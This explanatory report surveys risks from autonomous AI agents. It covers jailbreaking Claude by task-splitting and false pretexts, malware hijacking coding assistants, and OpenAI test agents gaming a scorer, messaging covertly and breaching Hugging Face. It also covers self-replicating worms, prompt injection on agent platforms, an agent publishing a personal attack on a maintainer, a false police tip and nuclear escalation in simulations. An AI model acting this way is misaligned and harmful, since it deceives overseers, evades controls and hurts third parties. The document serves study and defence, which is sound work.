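The hackers deployed Claude here, and their own incomplete understanding hindered them. Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check all its output. The victims benefited from these errors but can't rely on them, because a more accurate model would need less checking.

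Claude's refusals should have been another barrier. The hackers got past them by posing as employees of a security firm and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Checking requests one at a time can miss a harm that is apparent only when they are viewed together.

Attackers have since given agents more independence. In November 2026, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) adds that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces for defenders to detect. The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical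 Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since failed attacks are easier to overlook.

### Malware that uses the victim's own AI

On 26 August 2025, attackers inserted data-stealing malware into Nx, a popular tool that programmers use to build software. The infected versions stayed online for just over five hours and may have exposed thousands of developers, according to Kurmi (2025) of the security firm StepSecurity. This was a *supply-chain attack*, in which criminals tamper with a product that their victims already trust.

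The malware looked for AI coding tools on each machine, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini. Snyk, another security firm, found that it started these tools with their safety checks switched off and had them search for sensitive files. It then uploaded what it found to public web pages. Kurmi calls this the first known case of attackers using developers' AI assistants against them in this way.

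The attackers didn't have to supply an AI model or pay for one. Providers would also have had trouble stopping them by banning criminals' accounts, since the requests came from the victims' accounts. It is less clear how much the AI added. Malware has long been able to search for passwords and keys with ordinary code, and SecurityWeek describes this malware as built to search for them systematically. An AI tool could help most with files whose names and formats the attackers hadn't foreseen.

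A developer who installs a coding tool expects it to follow their instructions, but may not realise that another program on the same computer can also start the tool and instruct it. The lethal trifecta doesn't quite cover this case, because the malware didn't need to plant hostile text for the tool to find. If the company's employees can start the office assistant from their own computers, malware on one of those computers might be able to use the assistant's access to the customer list.

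### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. Some of the test tasks were accidentally impossible to complete. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

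The agents had found they could leave messages for one another through a service meant for downloading software, and they later got onto the internet through a flaw in it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check.

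OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the service and took it offline. They resumed testing on 7 July after some fixes, and the next day agents found another way to communicate. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not grasped what the message board meant.

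This resembles the misread warnings at Knight Capital, except that OpenAI's agents could change their approach after a fix. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the attack used at least three previously unknown flaws, and argues that earlier tests had shown such models were capable of it. OpenAI therefore had better evidence of its agents' capabilities than of how they would behave when stuck.

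Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the first step of the incident offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They gave 35 agents a task they couldn't finish without a missing key, and listed a shared message board in the settings. Eleven of the agents posted requests for help. When the settings listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted. In a variant with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. Removing the board evidently prevents posting more reliably than forbidding its use.

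When there is no attacker, most harm is more mundane. Wang and colleagues collected 72 incidents in which agents had caused real-world harm, 62 of which involved no attacker. The most common harm was lost data, for example when an agent ran a routine test that wiped a live database. When they recreated incidents, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the rate of harm for all five models tested, and to 2 per cent for one of them. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the rate at 83 to 98 per cent. But someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning, and a deployer with incomplete understanding may not know about it.

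OpenAI later found in tests that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Ordinary customers are therefore probably much safer than the July test suggests, but even a low rate can produce incidents across a very large number of tasks.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit a flaw shared by much of the web before website owners could fix it. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

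*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, before fixes were available, and says that mass activity began shortly after the fixes appeared. The internet company Cloudflare soon counted millions of attempts. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were still no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

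One reason was that the flaws were hard to exploit. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found them more complicated than expected. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) cites experts who said that most of the published attack methods worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The other likely reason was the speed of the response. Owners around the world rushed to install the fixes, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026), and some Japanese banks took services offline.

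If the websites were protected because the flaw was hard to exploit, more capable agents could remove that protection when the next flaw appears. If they were protected because their owners responded quickly, they will be safe only as long as owners keep responding that fast. The flaw was already becoming easier to exploit by 23 October, when *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a way around a standard protection against such attacks.

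The lack of reported break-ins by 26 October is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, and only five days had passed since the fixes. It's unclear how many of the attacks involved AI. At least some attempts came from operators of ordinary *botnets*, networks of hijacked devices that criminals have run for years.

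### An AI system that copies itself

An agent that copied itself and paid its own costs would have no deployer. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that starts inside an AI laboratory. It obtains extra computing power with requests that look legitimate, copies itself to outside servers, and funds them with the rewards that companies pay for reports of software flaws.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats how an autonomous AI agent would fund itself separately from how it would copy itself. The agent would have to earn an income, store it and spend it on computing. Because it has no legal identity, it would struggle to use a bank and would depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. Malware can avoid paying for computing power by stealing it.

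In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into a prepared server, install a model there and start it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the attempts it didn't refuse, up from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude agents installed a smaller model that anyone can download, because they had no access to their own files. One such model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts. In a separate run, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

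Guan and colleagues built a worm around a downloadable model and released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines. After seven days it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent. It also read published notices about three flaws that became public after the model was trained, and exploited them.

| Condition | Evidence | What the experiments left out |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a machine | Opus 4.6 gained full control in 35 of 36 attempts | Active defences |
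| Copy a model and start it | 29 of 36 attempts for Opus 4.6, 16 of 48 for Qwen3.6-27B | Copying a leading model, which may need much more hardware |
| Repeat from the copy | Three further machines in one chain, up to seven generations of the worm | Finding suitable machines on the open internet |
| Obtain computing power | The worm ran on hijacked processors | Earning enough money to pay for it |
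| Survive removal | The worm's design lets the remaining copies carry on | Defenders trying to remove every copy |
| Begin without an order | No spontaneous attempts in British government tests up to 2025 | The agent's own initiative, since people told it to spread |

One larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts at the third machine in a chain, but copies can keep trying, just as an attacker can keep rewording a planted message. Whether the number of copies grows depends on how many new ones each copy makes before someone removes it:

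new copies = attempts × share of machines that are suitable × success rate

Suppose a copy of the worm survives for ten days and makes one attempt an hour, 240 in total. At a 6 per cent success rate, it makes about 14 new copies if every machine is suitable. If only one machine in 500 is suitable, it makes 0.03 on average and the worm dies out. The number of copies grows only if at least one machine in about 14 is suitable. Every target in both experiments had a flaw, and Air and colleagues expect that finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors will be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the success rates are probably higher now, but few internet-facing servers had suitable processors in May.

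The evidence is mixed on whether AI models would try to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models' success rate at self-copying tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, though no model attempted it spontaneously. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own files in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents about plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. This uncertainty matters little for a worm that criminals release on purpose, because they can instruct it to spread.

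### How far AI helps defenders

The PHP audits show that AI can find dangerous flaws before criminals use them widely, but attacks surged once the fixes were released. A published fix helps attackers work out what was wrong, and Guan and colleagues' worm could turn public notices into attacks. Users therefore benefit from faster discovery only if they also install the fixes faster.

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws at once, because it covers every input within its stated limits, not only the inputs that someone tests. Writing proofs by hand is slow, and verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. AI systems that write proofs could make this kind of verification practical for much more software.

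Those limits can be narrow. For example, a proof might show only that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A proof also can't protect a system from passwords left in public. OpenAI's agents used such passwords, along with software flaws, against Hugging Face. The office leak didn't require a bug in the mail software.

Defenders therefore still need to detect intrusions. Hugging Face caught the July break-in with help from an AI-assisted detection system, according to Callahan of the news site Forkast. It disclosed the break-in three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved. Willison argues that the incident also shows how unequal access to AI models makes software harder to secure.

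Barriers work better when they are outside the systems the agent controls. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the machines it had taken over, so the researchers contained it with controls outside those machines. The Nx malware likewise switched off the safety checks inside its victims' AI tools. The company could therefore block outgoing customer files at its mail server rather than in the assistant's settings.

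## Autonomous AI and weapons

AI and weapons can combine in two ways. A military that already has weapons can use an AI system to watch for attacks, choose targets or advise commanders. An AI system can also help someone obtain a biological or chemical weapon.

An AI system's errors can cause harm when it is connected to a working weapon. For example, people may die if a warning system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. But errors usually prevent harm when a would-be attacker relies on a chatbot for instructions, because an attempt based on a wrong instruction will probably fail.

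Autonomy in a military system leaves people less time to catch an error, while for someone seeking a weapon it could replace missing skill. Incomplete understanding makes a military operator more dangerous, but it hinders an attacker who can't tell good advice from bad.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot tracked objects by radar and classified them automatically, though it used no modern AI.

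According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no response. The crew then fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

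According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), no single cause was to blame. FlightGlobal reports that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, though it seemed to the crew to be working normally. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, covering missiles from around the world, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. It adds that the aircraft was destroyed only three minutes after being classified as one.

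The battery was in "autonomous mode", which here meant that it lacked its full communications equipment and so had a poorer picture of the airspace. The inquiry also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, bringing the deaths to three. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names all three men. In a separate incident, reported by FlightGlobal, an American F-16 fired on a friendly Patriot radar after the system had mistakenly targeted the aircraft.

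### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction because he doubted that a real first strike would consist of only five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed them, and the satellite system was new. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

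| Step | Tornado, 2003 | Soviet alarm, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread signal | A friendly aircraft whose identification equipment had failed | Sunlight on clouds |
| Automatic classification | A missile attacking the battery | Five American missiles |
| Independent evidence | Little, because of poor communications | Ground radar showed nothing |
| Human decision | Fire | Report a malfunction |
| Result | Two deaths | No attack |

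Petrov knew his system could be wrong, and he had a second source of information. A successor who had watched the same system work for ten years might have been slower to doubt it, because of the automation complacency that psychologists have found in other monitoring jobs.

Modern AI would operate between the classification and the decision. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. An AI system that compared satellite and radar data within seconds might have helped Petrov.

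An AI system could also have made Petrov's job harder. If it had condensed the data into "missile attack detected" and listed three ways to retaliate, it might have left out the number of missiles, five, which made him suspicious. When one AI system both interprets the signal and recommends the response, an error in the interpretation carries over into the recommendation, even though the recommendation will look like a second opinion.

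People choosing targets can face similar time pressure, from the number of decisions as well as from an approaching missile. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the magazine's account is right, a person approved each strike but often had little time to check for errors.

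### Simulated crises

Researchers have used simulations to study how language models might behave in a nuclear crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each lead a fictional country for 14 simulated days. The models could choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran five models through three scenarios, ten times each.

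All five models escalated at the start, and some runs became much more violent from one day to the next. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.21 per cent of its actions in the scenario that began peacefully, or 1.2 nuclear actions per simulated fortnight. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in 7 per cent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

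Those models are long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results for 12 later models and finds still no way to verify that a model won't escalate a conflict catastrophically.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a more elaborate game for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Across 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each turn, both players publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

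At least one side used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a player at least threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when they were losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

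GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A defence ministry that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

Payne also designed the game to occasionally replace a player's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated a lesser but still extreme step that GPT-5.2 had chosen. These accidents are the closest the simulations come to the misread signal in the Patriot and Petrov cases.

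### Why the models escalate

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that training texts lead models to escalate conflicts. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or tolerating defeat, and to deter enemies, governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those discussions.

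In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes from the games rather than the AI. They placed AI players in a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side more nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

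League and Dawson made only a few runs. They also point out that their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, changing one feature at a time. Rivera and colleagues say they did not sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals.

Even if the objective does cause the escalation, militaries would still have reason for concern, because they give their staff objectives and would probably give them to an AI adviser too.

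### How often, and how consistently

The largest test is more reassuring about nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises. It varied the country and the wording and put every version to each model five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using a nuclear weapon less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

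Part of the gap between this figure and Payne's 95 per cent comes from counting answers in one study and games in the other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use per game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

The rest must come from other differences, such as opponents who strike back and a game that someone has to win.

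Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asks only once can't see that the next answer might differ. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

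Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all the simulations in English.

None of these experiments shows how a human commander would respond to the advice. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so they can't say whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than people. They also tested models without the instructions, documents and tools that a ministry would add. The simulations are therefore good evidence that a model's advice can change for reasons its user wouldn't notice, but weak evidence about how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war.

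### Policy on human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this principle for the United States and China.

These are political statements about the final decision, and they don't prevent a model from writing the summary a president relies on. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the principle into operational safeguards through security agreements. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review how its nuclear weapons systems could fail, because AI is entering these systems before the means to manage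 it are ready.

Rules for other weapons are looser. The 2023 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets. Some supervised systems that defend a site against fast attacks are also exempt from the directive's special senior review. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026, but international talks had not produced one by the end of 2025.

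Requiring human control would not by itself have saved the Tornado, because people already made the decision to fire. They needed more time or a second source of information. A useful safeguard would require one of these, such as confirmation from a sensor whose data the AI system doesn't process.

### The trial with 153 novices

In the second kind of scenario, the main question is *uplift*, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

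Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

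Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling.

But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

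Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Combining all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a very large benefit for novices unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

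### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic has since judged its newer models more dangerous. Its safety policy sets a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones.

In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

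Anthropic had reached the same two conclusions about the earlier Mythos 5, though it called the second "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with an undergraduate's technical knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons.

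These judgements are compatible with the trial, which tested older models with beginners. Many of the beginners couldn't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, as an expert can, and they struggled to use the models' help when it included incorrect genetic sequences.

Anthropic's main safeguard is to restrict what its public models will discuss. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Blocking the whole subject works even when nobody can tell what the user intends, but it also turns away students and doctors. Anthropic has also released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two describes Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards in biology and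 cybersecurity.

### From a chatbot to an agent with a laboratory

The trial tested novices who asked a chatbot for advice and then did the work themselves. An AI agent could instead send instructions to a company that performs experiments for customers, sometimes with robots. The trial's result doesn't apply to outsourced work, because outsourcing removes some of the obstacles the novices faced and adds others.

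Trained staff or machines would do the handling, so a customer's clumsiness would no longer matter. An agent could also read each result and correct its plan without relying on a beginner who might misunderstand. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems that make fewer errors in biological analysis, and warn against applying their own findings to models connected to laboratory automation tools.

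However, Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory and materials. An agent would have to pay for the work and get past any checks the supplier makes on customers and orders, and it would leave records. The supplier's staff might recognise a dangerous request, although they may not know what a project is for if they see only one part of it. The hackers who divided their attack into innocent-looking tasks for Claude exploited the same kind of ignorance.

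Researchers could test this by asking an agent to complete a harmless project through a laboratory service. The project would include an order that the service ought to question. This would measure both the agent's ability and the service's screening, which neither a trial with novices nor a written exam can do.

### How far existing obstacles help

Sceptics have good reasons to think both kinds of scenario improbable. Nuclear forces use more than one type of sensor and require people to authorise a launch. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that people must keep making nuclear decisions, and that refusing to use AI for analysis would also be risky because strategists would have less evidence. Payne agrees that no one proposes to let language models decide on nuclear use. In biology, more than nine in ten novices failed the core tasks even with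 a laboratory, free materials and unfiltered AI.

The record supports some of this confidence. Petrov's second sensor worked, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Payne points out that we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, so luck may partly explain the record. The Tornado also had several protections, including an identification signal, a trained crew and rules of engagement. The signal failed without the aircrew knowing, and the rules then permitted the crew on the ground to fire.

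The physical obstacles in biology most hinder beginners working alone. They matter less to a state programme that already has scientists and laboratories, and Anthropic cites American intelligence agencies' view that several states probably maintain such programmes. State programmes need less help but can make better use of it. Analysts should therefore write separate scenarios for a novice and a state laboratory, because evidence that one would fail is only weak evidence that the other would.

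## Autonomous AI on online platforms

Anyone with a phone can publish on an open online platform, meaning a website or app that accepts posts from strangers, such as a social network, review site or public code repository. These platforms were already hazardous before AI agents arrived. People can post almost anything, and recommendation systems, the software that picks what each user sees, spread whatever holds attention. Identity checks are also weak, so one person can run many accounts.

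In 2024 a programmer found a hidden back door in xz-utils, a small data-compression tool used across the internet. Whoever planted it had spent about two years earning the trust of the tool's overworked maintainer, while other accounts complained of slow progress and pressed for someone new to take over. As far as anyone knows, the attack didn't involve AI. Corrons, who works for the security company Gen, recalls the case in *AI gone wild* and imagines AI agents doing the same to hundreds of projects at once.

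An AI agent on an online platform can be a victim, if a stranger's post changes what it does, or an abuser, if it posts something harmful. It can be both if one stranger's post leads it to harm someone else.

### How prompt injection works

A prompt injection could work on the office assistant because the software that runs an agent combines the operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just fetched, such as an email or a web page, into one long text for the model. Labels mark the source of each part, and developers train models to give fetched text less authority, but this training only makes models more likely to respect the labels.

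Databases once had a similar weakness, because criminals could type a command into a box meant for a name and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so the database now treats anything typed in the box as data. Nobody has found an equivalent separation for language models, which have to interpret the fetched text to be useful.

An attacker on a platform doesn't need the victim's address. Suppose 500 companies have agents that read the same review site, and someone posts a review with a planted instruction. If each agent had an independent 1 per cent chance of obeying, five would obey on average, and the chance that at least one did would be over 99 per cent. In practice, many of the agents would run on the same model and respond alike, so it is more likely that none would obey or that a great many would.

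Gen, which sells protection against such attacks, tested a real agent platform by giving an agent a manipulated email to read. According to Corrons, the agent ran system commands, leaked data and destroyed files, although the testers exploited no software flaw and left the platform in its default state. Corrons doesn't report how many attempts this took, so the success rate is unknown.

Hostile text can also come from another agent. Corrons warns that when several agents cooperate, one may mistake another's proposal for the user's approval and act on it. In early 2026, people connected a very large number of agents to a website where the agents would read one another's posts.

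### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The agents ran on OpenClaw, which Willison describes as an open-source tool that runs on the user's own device and connects to messaging apps. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, earlier agent-building tools required users to write code, but anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw. Owners could let it read their email, open their files, browse the web and run commands on their computers. That access gave an agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and many owners had never managed software with such powers.

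Owners could extend their agents with "skills", packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, for the agent to follow. Corrons reports that in late January researchers at OpenSourceMalware found 14 malicious skills in ClawHub, the official collection. Their makers had disguised them as cryptocurrency trading tools and added unusually long documentation to make them look legitimate. Within days the security firm Koi checked all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent. Much of the increase came from a more thorough search, so the two counts don't measure how fast the problem grew. The share of users affected could also differ from 12 per cent, because people install some skills far more than others.

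Moltbook, which opened in the same month, was a discussion site modelled on Reddit where agents posted and people were only supposed to watch. Owners signed up an agent by sending it a link to a file of instructions. Willison pointed out at the time that the file told the agent to return every few hours, fetch new instructions from the site and follow them. Whoever controlled the site could therefore direct every agent that followed this routine.

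The security firm Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open to the public. The database exposed 1.5 million keys that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, so they could have planted instructions in a popular post that thousands of agents would read. Wiz told Moltbook, which closed the hole within hours. An insecure website, agents that obey what they read and owners who had given them access to their email were all familiar weaknesses, but together they could have let one intruder reach the computers of thousands of strangers.

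Most of the public attention went to the posts, in which agents seemed to found religions and discuss their own existence. Corrons thinks this is the kind of story that models learn to produce from their training text. People also wrote or prompted many of the posts. Wiz found that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an account was an AI. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* cites a Tsinghua University study which estimated that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity. The article adds that it's unclear whether they typed the posts themselves or told their agents what to write.

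Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents left alone will organise themselves. But the keys and the malicious skills were real whether people or agents wrote the posts, so it is much better evidence of how much access people will give to software they don't understand.

### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a minor speed improvement for a task the project had labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh rejected the submission, which Willison (2026) judged to be clearly AI-generated. The agent behind the account, which was called MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh personally and alleged prejudice.

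The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The owner had told it to find bugs, fix them, answer comments and keep a blog, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

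The owner sensibly gave the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which kept the owner's personal data out of the agent's reach. This didn't protect anyone else, because the agent could still publish. The owner also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The Shamblog finds no sign of the elaborate tricks that people normally use to get around a model's safety training. OpenClaw lets agents edit this file, and the owner said they didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The agent may also have picked up some of its combativeness from the time it spent on Moltbook early on, which would mean that one platform had a harmful influence on it before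 it abused another. Nobody has published the logs that would show whether this happened.

It is also uncertain how independently the agent acted. According to data on The Shamblog, it was publicly active for 59 hours without a break, and the attack appeared eight hours in. No person could keep that up, so software almost certainly did the posting. But an owner could have ordered the attack with a single message before or during the run, which Willison noted would have been easy. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without such an order, a 20 per cent chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are one well-informed person's estimates, and they rest partly on a statement by an anonymous owner who had good reason to play down their own role.

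Whether the owner intended the attack matters a great deal to an analyst choosing barriers. Requiring the owner's approval before each post would probably have stopped an attack the owner never intended, but it would do nothing against an owner who wanted one. Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters little, since harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way, and that is true for the target.

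The damage seems to have been limited. Shambaugh knew at once that the author was an AI agent and published a reply the same day. Then a reporter for the technology site Ars Technica used AI to produce quotations that Shambaugh had never given, and the site ran them in an article about the affair. The site retracted the article and the reporter apologised. According to Shambaugh, the reporter had a name and a reputation to lose, but the agent had neither, and readers couldn't tell who was responsible for it.

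### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Anthropic's account as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had given the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page about the murder, with a form for tips from the public. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby around the time of the murder, but the page contained no description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

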